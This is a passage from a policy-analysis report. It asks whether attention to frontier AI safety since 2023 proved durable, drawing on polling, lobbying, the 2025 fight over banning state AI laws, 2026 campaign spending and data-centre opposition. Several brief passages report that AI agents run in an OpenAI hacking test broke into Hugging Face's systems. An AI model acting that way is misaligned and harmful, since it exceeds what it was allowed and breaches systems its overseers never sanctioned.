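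The seven indicators aren't independent, so adding them up would be a mistake. One vote in a legislature can create a binding duty, a budget and permanent posts, and counting these as three successes would count the same vote three times. Strength on one indicator can also make up for weakness on others, particularly when many people must agree before anyone can remove a rule.

### One duty in four forms

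Suppose the US government wants any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to notify the Department of Commerce and share its safety-test results. This requirement could appear in a company pledge, an executive order, an agency rule or a statute. Until someone removes it, the duty is the same in all four, except that no court would enforce the pledge.

| Where the duty appears | Who must act to undo it | Who can stop them |
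|---|---|---|
| Company pledge | The company | Nobody |
| Executive order | The president | Nobody, unless Congress enacts the duty as law |
| Agency rule | The agency, usually with approval from the White House office that reviews rules | A court, if someone with a right to sue brings a case |
| Statute | 218 representatives, 60 senators in practice, and the president | 218 representatives, 41 senators, or the president with the support of a third of either chamber |

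A single decision can undo either the pledge or the order. If one company withdraws from a joint pledge, the others are still committed, but they have a reason to withdraw too.

Two offices normally have to agree to cancel the agency rule. The agency must then publish its proposal, take public comments and give reasons that a judge will accept, which often takes a year or more. For a limited period after a rule is completed, Congress can cancel it more quickly by simple majorities in both chambers, if the president signs. A rule that an agency completes in a president's last months is therefore much less secure than one from the first year.

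Enacting the statute requires the support of 279 people if every member of Congress votes. The House needs 218 of its 435 members, the Senate in practice needs 60 of its 100 to end debate, and the president has to sign. If the president vetoes the bill, the number rises to 357, because an override takes two thirds of each chamber (290 representatives and 67 senators). The Senate could change the 60-vote rule by majority vote, and it already exempts some budget measures, but a simple reporting requirement would be unlikely to qualify for that exemption.

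A policy also needs little support to survive once it has become law. Supporters of an executive order must persuade whoever is president to keep it, whereas 41 senators can block a statute's repeal even if its opponents hold the presidency, the House and the other 59 Senate seats. An elite-driven surge with a thin base of support can therefore have durable results if its leaders get a statute passed before the opportunity ends.

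The count has limits as a measure of durability. A statute with an expiry date lapses unless its supporters win a new majority to renew it. A hostile president may also leave a statute in place but appoint officials who never enforce it. The numbers also apply only to the United States. A British government with a firm majority in the House of Commons can repeal an Act about as easily as it can pass one, because the House of Lords can usually only delay a bill. In the European Union, repealing a law such as the AI Act normally takes a proposal from the European Commission, a majority in the European Parliament and the agreement of at least 55 per cent of member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population.

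### Early and late signs

The test's main weakness is that several of its indicators take years to appear. Salience, legal text, funding and the number of posts can be observed within about a year. Company investment takes longer, and the strength of the policy's defenders remains largely unknown until someone attacks the policy. Survival of a change of government can only be observed after one happens, and even then one election isn't conclusive.

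*How long do policy changes matter* estimates that half of the policies that pass are still in place about 50 years later, with much less risk of repeal after the first few decades. As a rough illustration, if durable policies had a half-life of 50 years, shallow ones had a half-life of 4 years, and the risk of repeal were constant, 96 per cent of the durable policies and 59 per cent of the shallow ones would still exist after three years. Finding that a policy had survived that long would multiply the odds of its being durable by only 1.6 (96/59). Finding that it had survived ten years would multiply them by about 5.

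A policy's early end is more informative than its survival. On the same assumptions, about 20 per cent of shallow policies but under 2 per cent of durable ones would end within fifteen months, so an end in that period would multiply the odds that a policy was shallow by about 11. The true multiplier is probably lower, because even in groups of policies that tend to last, the risk of ending is highest in the early decades. The multiplier also applies to a single policy rather than the whole surge, since an executive order can end while an institute created in the same surge survives.

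A change of government is a better test of durable attention if the new leaders wanted to end the policy. Britain's Labour government had no strong reason to close Sunak's institute in 2024, so the institute faced an easier test that year than its American counterpart did under Trump.

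## How much did the public care?

In 2023 most Americans told pollsters that AI was dangerous and that they wanted the government to control it, but hardly any considered it one of the country's main problems. Both were still true in 2025. AI became an election issue in 2026, mostly because of data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run their models.

### Broad agreement in 2023

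In July 2023 the polling company YouGov asked 1,001 American voters about the extinction statement published that May, which ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and 70 per cent agreed with it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) confirms that YouGov used the statement's exact words. In the same poll, 72 per cent wanted to slow AI development and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up. Republicans were about as likely as Democrats to think that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence (78 and 75 per cent).

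The client was the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a new think tank that advocates government action against extreme AI risks. It released the results to announce its launch, in *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, which described the institute's core mission as demonstrating "that the general public has valid concerns about the future of AI". An organisation with that mission has a motive to choose questions that bring out concern. The release is also a little careless, giving the share of voters who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe as 83 per cent at the top and 86 per cent further down.

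But pollsters with other clients got similar answers. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61 per cent of Americans believed AI could threaten civilisation. It came out on 17 May, two weeks before the extinction statement, so the executives who signed the statement can't have created the worry. In early June Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, put the statement to 2,407 American adults and estimated that 59 per cent of the population agreed with it and 26 per cent disagreed. Agreement was 11 points lower than in AIPI's result but still a clear majority.

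Europeans were less sure. In a British poll that Public First, a research company, published before the Bletchley summit, 48 per cent agreed with the statement, 12 per cent disagreed and 40 per cent did neither. A UK government survey of several countries found agreement ranging from 56 per cent in South Korea to 40 per cent in Germany. More than half of respondents in nearly every country worried about humans losing control of AI. Public agreement with the statement was evidently a poor guide to which governments would legislate, since the binding AI Act applies in Germany, where agreement was lowest.

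### Low priority in 2023

Morning Consult, another polling company, surveyed 2,203 American adults from 27 to 29 October 2023, the weekend before Biden signed his executive order. It asked them to rate 15 political priorities. Axios' *Poll* (2023) reports that regulating AI came 11th, with 27 per cent calling it a top priority and another 33 per cent calling it an important but lower priority. Preventing a government shutdown, cutting the deficit, reforming health care and stimulating the economy ranked highest. Yet 69 per cent of respondents said they were concerned about the development of AI. Axios thought the lack of urgency might lead Congress to leave regulation until after the 2024 election.

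Public concern about AI looks even lower when people can choose only one issue. AI Impacts, a research group that reviewed American polls, reports that less than 1 per cent of people considered AI the most important political issue. It also found that, when asked about specific threats, people worried more about nuclear war, climate change and pandemics than about AI, even though most Americans agreed that AI belonged alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

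Peters and Hogwood found that officials rarely set up new government bodies before the public is much concerned about an issue, but they did so for AI when almost nobody named it as the main problem. This supports the view that the surge was elite-driven, although public concern may still peak later.

Rethink Priorities also estimated that, in daily life, 68 per cent of Americans worried about AI's negative effects "only a little bit" or not at all. Since 59 per cent agreed with the extinction statement, at least 27 per cent of adults (59 + 68 − 100) must have agreed with it while hardly worrying.

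Rethink Priorities had asked the same question about worry in April, before the statement came out. By June the share who worried "not at all" had fallen from 27 to 24 per cent, and the share who worried "a fair amount" had risen from 21 to 24 per cent. It cautions that the true change may have been negligible. Either way, the statement made little difference to how much people worried, though it was one of the year's most publicised warnings.

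In the release that announced "overwhelming concern", AIPI conceded that AI was "less salient as a political issue than other topics". It attributed this to AI's moderate effects so far.

### How the question changes the answer

Rethink Priorities' two surveys also show that answers can depend heavily on the choices a pollster offers. In April, respondents rated the chance of human extinction from AI on a scale of phrases, and an estimated 66 per cent of the population thought it "not at all likely". June respondents gave a percentage for the chance by 2100. The median was 15 per cent, and only about 13 per cent of people would have answered exactly zero. Many people who would put the risk at 1 per cent probably call that "not at all likely" when they have only phrases to choose from, and others probably guess high when they have to supply a number. Nothing that happened between the surveys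 could plausibly explain such a difference.

Questions about salience have the same problem. Before the November 2026 congressional elections, Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters how important each of 16 issues was to their vote. AI came 11th, just behind abortion and gun policy, with 44 per cent calling it very important. Morning Consult's 2023 figure of 27 per cent is not comparable, because Morning Consult asked adults about regulating AI, whereas Pew asked registered voters about AI in general. Pew also let respondents call any number of issues very important. Its percentages add up to 823, so the average voter chose about eight of the 16.

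AI ranked 11th in both the 2023 and 2026 polls, but how much the public cared may still have changed, because a rank depends on what else is on the list. Legalising marijuana was one of the few items below AI in 2023, while in 2026 AI ranked above environment and climate policy.

Polling on the 2026 election produced the widest gap. In an NBC News exit poll, 23 per cent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Yet when NBC asked voters in October for the most important issue facing the country, only 3 per cent chose AI data centres, as Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) notes. Both results can be right, because a voter may have several major reasons for a choice but only one top issue. Voters may also give exit pollsters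 reasons that had little to do with their decision.

It is also unclear what the exit-poll voters had in mind. Nazzaro and Frazin say the question was about data centres. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* says it was about "AI and data centers", and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports a similar result for "AI data centers". Voters could have answered "crucial" because they were angry about electricity bills or because they feared losing control of AI.

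Support for AI safety looks strongest when pollsters mention no other issue and don't ask voters to give anything up, as in the following two polls. Fox News (2026) polled 1,002 registered voters in May 2026, and 77 per cent said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Before the midterms, Quinnipiac University found that nearly three-quarters of voters were more likely to support a candidate who favoured stricter guardrails for AI, as WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* reports.

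| What the pollster asked | Result | Effect of the format |
|---|---|---|
| Whether voters agree with the extinction statement (AIPI, July 2023) | 70% agree | Exaggerates commitment, because agreeing costs nothing |
| How urgent AI regulation is (Fox News, May 2026) | 77% extremely or very urgent | Exaggerates priority, because AI has no competition |
| Whether data centres affected people's votes (NBC exit poll in Nazzaro and Frazin, November 2026) | 56% crucial or major | Exaggerates influence, because voters can give many reasons |
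| How important each of 16 issues is to people's votes (Pew Research Center, October 2026) | 44% very important for AI | Exaggerates priority, though less, because voters can choose every issue |
| Which issue is the most important (NBC poll in Reason, October 2026) | 3% AI data centres | Hides any issue that people rank second or third |

These percentages can't be converted into one another. To find out whether opinion changed, a pollster has to ask the same kind of sample the same question again.

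### Jobs, data centres and catastrophe

Most public fears about AI have little to do with what the delegates discussed at Bletchley. When Morning Consult asked Americans in 2023 to describe their worries about AI in their own words, the most common answers concerned jobs, misinformation and privacy.

An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll from October 2026 separates the fears more precisely. Respondents judged whether the growth of AI carried a "high risk" of various consequences, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gives the results:

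| Consequence | Share who see a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| Elimination of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make decisions without AI | 62% |
| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

A third of the population sees a high risk of extinction, which is a lot of people, but almost twice as many see a high risk to jobs. Unemployment is also easier for people to imagine in their own homes. In June 2026, about half of Americans feared that AI could put someone in their household out of work, according to Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026).

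*From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, and those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. The researchers had no obvious reason to want this result, since they take existential risk seriously themselves and write that early warnings of mortal danger had moved them to act.

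Opposition to data centres is a stronger guide to voting than any of these fears. Pew found that 61 per cent of voters disliked political leaders who supported building data centres nearby, while 8 per cent liked such leaders. Even Republicans disliked them by three to one, though 42 per cent of Republicans had no view either way. That November, voters decided 41 local measures about data centres and sided with the industry on only one or two, depending on the count.

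Their reasons were mostly local. Reason's Christian Britschgi, who supports data centres, thinks the main one was fear of higher electricity prices. Quinnipiac's Tim Malloy mentioned noise, energy use and the environment. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that concern about AI's environmental effects had grown over the previous year. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres also represented a fear of being replaced by AI. He may be right, but his organisation benefits if people read the vote as a judgement on AI as a whole.

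The distinction matters for frontier safety because a politician can satisfy most of these voters without doing anything about dangerous models. A county that bans a data centre may push the project into the next state, where the company can train the same model without testing it. But a national moratorium on construction could slow frontier development, whatever its supporters' motives.

Disliking AI is also different from wanting the government to regulate it. In October 2026, Americans under 30 were the most likely to say that AI was bad for society (65 per cent, against 53 per cent of those aged 40 and over). But in Fox News's poll that May, 69 per cent of voters under 30 called regulation urgent, compared with 84 per cent of those aged 65 and over.

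Worry about AI has also become more partisan. In AIPI's 2023 poll, Democrats and Republicans were almost equally likely to say that AI could threaten humanity's existence. By October 2026, 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, and Pew found a 20-point gap between the parties on whether AI was very important to people's votes. The questions differ, so the size of the change is uncertain. Part of the change may be due to Trump, who has called warnings about AI a "hoax". If the gap lasts, frontier safety could gain the backing of a party, which Leicht found it lacked in 2025, but safety policy would then be at risk whenever that party lost power.

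### What the incidents of 2026 may have added

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a report on the attack in August, and over the following weeks technology leaders called for the industry to slow down. Until then, most evidence that AI systems might escape their operators' control had come from laboratory tests, which few voters follow.

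People judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* applies this idea to internet searches. Public searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. Parents could imagine such a death in their own family, and it raised interest in regulation more than two years of expert warnings had.

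The October 2026 poll fits this explanation. In it, 73 per cent of people rated hacking by AI as a high risk, more than for any other risk, including majorities in every party and age group. But without the same question from before July, nobody can say how much of that concern was new. Other polls suggest that the incidents did little to change people's general view of regulation. In May, before the attack, a Fox News poll found that 77 per cent considered regulation urgent. In the autumn, nearly three-quarters of voters preferred a candidate who supported stricter guardrails, close to the 72 per cent who wanted slower development in 2023, although those questions differ too.

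If the incidents made AI more important to voters, this happened while candidates were fighting over data centres, and the polls can't separate the two causes. The data-centre dispute better explains the votes that November, because it was the subject of the ballot measures and of many candidates' advertisements. The incidents may have more effect on what the public comes to mean by AI safety. Voters who had thought of rogue AI as a film plot now had a real break-in to think of, even if electricity prices still mattered more to them.

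### Did support fall between 2023 and 2025?

Polls do not show that the public turned against AI regulation before governments did. The clearest comparison is from a Napolitan News Service (2025) survey of 1,000 registered voters that December, in which 77 per cent were concerned that AI would take jobs, 9 points more than in June 2023. If the earlier sample was about the same size, the rise is too large to be sampling error. However, these figures measure concern about jobs, not about catastrophic risk.

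*From Catastrophic to Concrete* puts concern about loss of control at a steady level of around 60 per cent across various polls, but notes that some surveys point to a decline in worry about AI's harms. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) found that in August 2025, 67 per cent of Americans expected AI to have unpredictable consequences that people would ultimately be unable to control. That is 6 points higher than the share who believed in May 2023 that AI could threaten civilisation, but "unpredictable consequences" is a milder phrase, so the difference isn't evidence of growing fear. Ipsos also found that 68 per cent, including majorities across partisan groups, wanted the government to regulate AI to ensure public safety, seven months after Trump had revoked Biden's order.

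AI was still a minor issue for the public in mid-2025, and its salience hadn't risen much since 2023. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland) in June 2025. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, among other problems.

Opinions that people rarely think about can also change quickly. Kestin and Soares surveyed 89 people before and after a public event at Harvard in March 2026. Soares, who runs an institute that warns of extinction from AI, made his case for about 13 minutes and then took questions. Of the 15 attendees who had known only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher probability of catastrophe afterwards and none gave a lower one. The attendees had chosen to come, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, so the result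 can't be applied to the whole public. It does suggest that many newcomers don't have firm views on catastrophic risk, and a persuasive speaker on the other side might sway them just as easily.

Public support for controlling AI was broad but weakly held throughout the period, and it did not collapse in 2025. The governments that changed course that year were not following their voters, most of whom still favoured regulation. The strong version of Leicht's claim is right that these governments had little to fear from the public, but the reason was that very few people were likely to vote on the issue.

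## Were there organised groups to defend the policy?

A policy can survive public indifference if an organised group defends it. In 2023 the groups most worried about frontier AI were tiny and had only just begun to lobby. Three years later, a campaign group with similar aims spent more than $60 million on the congressional elections, and a far larger movement had formed against data centres. But many of the people involved in these efforts joined for reasons that had little to do with an AI catastrophe.

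### The safety groups of 2023

Until late 2023, most organisations that worried about extinction from AI did not lobby Congress directly. Their donors paid for AI specialists on congressional staffs and funded think tanks such as RAND, as Borderlon reported in *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying*. Then two nonprofits, the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety, registered their first lobbyists. The Center for AI Policy wanted Congress to make developers liable for severe harms, require permits for high-risk systems and let regulators pause a project in an emergency, all of which went further than Biden's order.

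The Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement, lobbied through an Action Fund formed in July 2023. The nonprofit database Cause IQ lists the fund as having two employees, $718,870 in revenue and $139,139 in expenses that year. Its programmes were lobbying, research, workshops and conferences, so senators could ignore it with little electoral risk.

Some organisations that lobbied on AI did have millions of members. *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, by the consumer group Public Citizen, ranks the 50 organisations with the most AI lobbyists in 2023. The list includes the AFL-CIO and AARP, which represents older Americans. Both could have threatened a senator's seat, but the AFL-CIO went to Schumer's forums to talk about jobs and pay.

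### The companies' lobbyists

Public Citizen found 566 organisations lobbying on AI in 2023, up from 272 the year before. They employed 2,136 lobbyists, many of whom had several clients. Companies and trade groups did most of the hiring. *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?* (Henshall, 2024) gives lower counts but a steeper proportional rise, from 158 organisations to 451.

The safety groups had far less money. Henshall's article, reposted by the forum user Espiritdescali, gives spending figures, and Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025) adds figures for OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

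| Organisation | Spending on federal lobbying, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft | More than $10 million each |
| Information Technology Industry Council | $2.7 million |
| Andreessen Horowitz | $950,000 |
| OpenAI | $260,000 |
| Mozilla Foundation | $120,000 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $80,000 |

These totals exaggerate the opposition to frontier rules, because they cover every subject a company lobbied on. Public Citizen's count has a similar problem. Its ten largest employers of AI lobbyists include General Motors, an insurers' association and the tax software company Intuit. Technology companies accounted for only a fifth of the hiring. Most of these lobbyists probably never discussed a frontier model, but their employers already had people in Washington who could object if a bill affected them.

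The safety groups felt outnumbered. In ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, Tegmark, who had started the pause letter, compared briefing Congress to explaining something in the front row of a heavy metal concert. By the spring of 2024 the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte was calling licences for frontier AI "the wrong path". He said his colleagues had become more realistic and no longer expected evil robots to take over the world, according to *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*. Lobbyists may have helped to persuade them, although legislators could also have lost interest on their own.

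OpenAI raised its lobbying budget to $1.7 million in 2024. AI-risk and civil-rights groups still spent far less than AI companies in 2025, typically in the low six figures or less, as Truthout's *Once a niche topic in federal lobbying* reports. That year, 91 of the 100 organisations with the most AI lobbyists were companies or their trade associations, according to Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI*.

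### The ban on state AI laws

The policy's defenders faced their first large test in 2025, when House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into Trump's budget bill. The ban was a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, and it threatened every state rule on AI, including any future rule on frontier models.

Ted Cruz, who by then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a condition of federal grants for broadband and AI, because Senate rules keep most non-budget provisions out of such bills. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reports that this backfired when advocacy groups warned that a state that regulated AI could lose its share of the whole $42 billion broadband programme, not just of the $500 million in new money. Senators could then oppose the ban to protect internet connections in their own states, without having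 any view on AI.

Others opposed the ban for their own reasons. Parents whose children had died because of online harms appealed to senators. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas, called the ban's defeat a win for Republican governors (WCCB Charlotte, *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*). Members of consumer groups phoned their senators, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on Resounding Rebuke of AI Regulation Moratorium in the Senate* (2025). Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, helped mobilise opposition on the right by presenting the ban as a gift to Silicon Valley (Tran, *The Age of AI Anxiety*, 2025).

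Republicans also had their own state laws to protect. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025) analysed a database of state legislation and found that states Trump won in 2024 enacted 136 of the 219 AI bills signed in 2025 up to August. Few of these laws would have placed much burden on AI laboratories. Another tracker, which counts only laws that apply to private companies across all sectors, listed six.

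The decisive senator was Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, which has laws protecting artists and children from some uses of AI. At the end of June she agreed with Cruz on a weaker ban that was supposed to spare such laws. Advocacy groups argued that a loophole would still let the ban override Tennessee's laws. Blackburn withdrew from the deal and sponsored an amendment to delete the ban, with partners including the Democrat Maria Cantwell and the Republican Susan Collins. The Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 at about 4:30 in the morning on 1 July, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). The Dallas Express (2025) reported that the only vote against it came from Thom Tillis, a Republican who was not seeking re-election.

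The margin exaggerates the strength of the opposition. Brodkin (2025) reported in *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* that Cruz joined the 99 once he had accepted defeat. Cruz also claimed that the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it. Having just lost, he had an interest in saying so, but if he was right, the result depended on one senator's judgement about one state's laws. Deleting the ban also did not endanger the rest of the bill, which Trump signed three days later.

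Almost none of the public argument was about catastrophe. Cantwell spoke of robocalls, deepfakes and the safety of self-driving vehicles in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The Texas state senator Angela Paxton spoke of protecting children. There was not yet a major state law on frontier safety to defend, because California's governor had vetoed the best-known bill in 2024. The safety groups still benefited, because states remained free to pass such laws later, but the coalition that helped them mostly had other aims.

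### Campaign money in 2026

After the vote, both sides set up super PACs for the 2026 elections. These committees can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wanted light federal rules in place of state ones. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican one, founded a rival network, Public First, for candidates who favoured regulation, as Gold (2025) reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*. It has the same name as the British research company that had polled on the extinction statement.

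Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* lists Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz among the donors to Leading the Future. Anthropic gave half of the $80 million that Public First's super PAC had raised. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published soon after the November vote, reports the results.

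| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of influence, because the group supported many candidates in safe seats. Some of the candidates it backed also didn't share its aims. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who became governor-elect of Florida, and he later endorsed state AI regulation.

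Bores, who sponsored New York's frontier safety law, became a test of whether industry money could punish a legislator for writing one. He lost his primary for a Manhattan seat in June 2026, even though Public First spent almost twice as much as its rival, Leading the Future. Other legislators might have concluded that such laws could damage their careers. But the winning side also lost funding as a result. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation, and Ron Conway, the only named Democratic donor to Leading the Future, said he would not give again.

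Both networks then grew cautious, putting only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarised in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). A smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, spent more than $1 million against the Democratic congressman Jimmy Gomez and the Republican candidate Aaron Flint, who both lost (UA.News, *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*). No safety group could have paid for such a campaign in 2023. It is unclear whether the money decided either race, especially Flint's, since he was a Republican running in a year when Democrats won widely.

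Candidates had also started to raise the subject. In August 2026 the Washington Post examined 1,200 campaign websites and found AI policies in nearly 40 per cent of races for Congress and governor, according to World Journal's *選民對AI焦慮成候選人聚焦政見 關注度勝以色列、種族主義*. PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* notes that data centres accounted for the largest share of those policies. Gizmodo's *Report on Candidates for Office Finds AI Is More Talked-About Than Racism* attributes 90 per cent of the attention to "broad AI harms" to Democrats and 76 per cent of the attention to China and national security to Republicans. Gizmodo's breakdown has no separate category for catastrophic risk, which could be counted under either heading.

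### Opposition to data centres

Unlike the members of the 2023 safety groups, the people fighting data centres lived and voted where politicians needed support. Politico found planned or unfinished data centres in 40 of the 69 competitive House districts, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *What Most Battleground House Districts Have In Common*. A town can also stop a data centre much more easily than a new model, because companies need local permits to build one, as Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) points out.

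The movement began in separate local disputes. In Memphis, Black-led environmental groups challenged pollution from a site run by Musk's AI company, and Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces much of the national opposition to that fight. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, estimated that opponents blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion by June 2025. Data Center Watch warned that construction was booming at the time, so opponents also had more projects to fight, according to Mother Jones' *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025).

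By 2026, politicians were changing their positions on data centres. Frank Pallone, a centrist Democratic congressman from New Jersey, faced a primary opponent who accused him of doing nothing about electricity bills. He won in June and a few weeks later defied his party's leaders by backing a proposed national ban on data centres. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, went from generally supporting data centres to favouring restrictions. According to an NPR analysis in MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026), that year's campaigns had spent more than $45 million on advertisements mentioning data centres by early September.

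Citizens initiated more than half of the local measures on the November ballot. The texts of those measures are a better guide to what the citizens wanted than most polls. The most common measures capped a site's electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts, while others limited a building's size or paused approvals for a period such as 180 days, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). None of these provisions concerns what a company may train on the site's computers.

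The effect on AI development was small at first. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expected to bring 38 gigawatts online by 2027. Data Center Watch's totals are much larger, probably because it counts projects that opponents obstructed by any means.

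### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal means of slowing AI development, in case a slowdown became necessary.

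Unlike the 2023 pause letter, the statement did not ask anyone to stop. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause but wanted the option to pause. A company that slowed down alone would lose ground to its rivals, so each had a reason to want a rule that applied to all.

The signatories were an elite, like those of 2023, and 1,200 people cannot decide an election. But the laboratories depend on their employees, and employees at OpenAI had already influenced its president's political donations. Signing also required little sacrifice, particularly at Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed too. The letter would be better evidence of a constituency if employees also refused to work on a model, or gave up pay, to defend a binding limit.

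### Late allies or heirs of 2023?

The history since 2023 supports two explanations of where the new defenders came from. The one less flattering to the safety movement is that a constituency formed late and for other reasons. The groups that defeated the ban on state AI laws talked about children, artists and broadband, and the ballot measures were about electricity. In March 2026 the political analyst Noah Daponte-Smith expected AI to be "background music" in the elections, making people more anxious about the economy, according to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*. On this view, the attention of 2023 was no less shallow because AI regulation had defenders by 2026.

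Alternatively, the warnings of 2023 may have given the later movement its leaders and language. Amodei signed the extinction statement in 2023, and his company supplied half the money for Public First's super PAC. According to InfluenceWatch, the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund co-sponsored California's vetoed bill. Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* reports that Bores received donations from people associated with effective altruism. Some politicians had also adopted the argument. In his victory speech, the Georgia senator Jon Ossoff attacked technology billionaires who build bunkers while warning of human extinction.

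The best evidence for this explanation comes from the political right. In May 2026 Bannon and about 60 others, including some three dozen church leaders, signed a letter from the conservative group Humans First. They asked Trump to have the government vet "potentially dangerous" frontier models before companies could release them, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of 'potentially dangerous' AI systems*. Biden's order had only required companies to report their test results. They signed the letter two months before the Hugging Face attack, so the attack can't have prompted it. They also mentioned children, workers and the American "way of life". They may have reached the idea of testing without help from the advocates of 2023.

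The national groups and their politicians have well-documented links to 2023. There is much less evidence that the people who voted against data centres had ever heard of the extinction statement. Researchers could look for a connection in the local groups' grants, staff and early petitions. The warnings probably contributed little if electricity prices and planned construction alone predict where opposition arose, and more if, among towns with similar bills and projects, those where safety advocates had been active organised sooner.

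Researchers could also use elections to help tell the explanations apart, if they compared similar districts where one candidate campaigned on dangerous AI models and another only on electricity bills. Bores's defeat isn't enough evidence, because it was a single primary and $23 million of AI-linked money was spent on it.

The most revealing test of support for frontier safety would be a bargain designed to split the coalition. Congress could offer to protect children and artists and keep household electricity bills down in return for overriding state laws on frontier models. If unions, parents' groups and opponents of data centres rejected that offer, frontier safety would have a real constituency. Cruz's 2025 compromise came close to such an offer, but its opponents fought it because they thought its protections for children and artists were inadequate. It is not known whether they would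 accept a version with adequate protections.

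## What did the US Congress produce in 2023 and 2024?

In 2023 and 2024, members of Congress introduced about 400 bills that mentioned AI and passed five of them. None of the five imposed requirements on companies specifically for building frontier models. The groups that organised to defend AI rules in 2025 therefore had no federal statute on frontier safety to protect.

### Counting the bills

The usual figures for AI bills in Congress come from the AI Index, a yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), whose researchers search legislation for the term "artificial intelligence". The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* counts 88 federal bills proposed in 2022, and 181 proposed in 2023, when one passed. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* lowers the 2023 total to 171 and counts 221 bills proposed in 2024, when four passed.

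A Congress lasts two years, and a bill introduced in the first year can pass in the second, so the passage rate for a single year is misleading. The 118th Congress sat from January 2023 to January 2025, and its numbering of bills and laws gives the totals for all subjects.

| | Introduced | Passed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI bills, 2023 | 181 | 1 | 0.6% |
| AI bills, 2024 | 221 | 4 | 1.8% |
| AI bills, both years | 402 | 5 | 1.2% |
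| All bills and joint resolutions, both years | About 16,500 | 274 | 1.7% |

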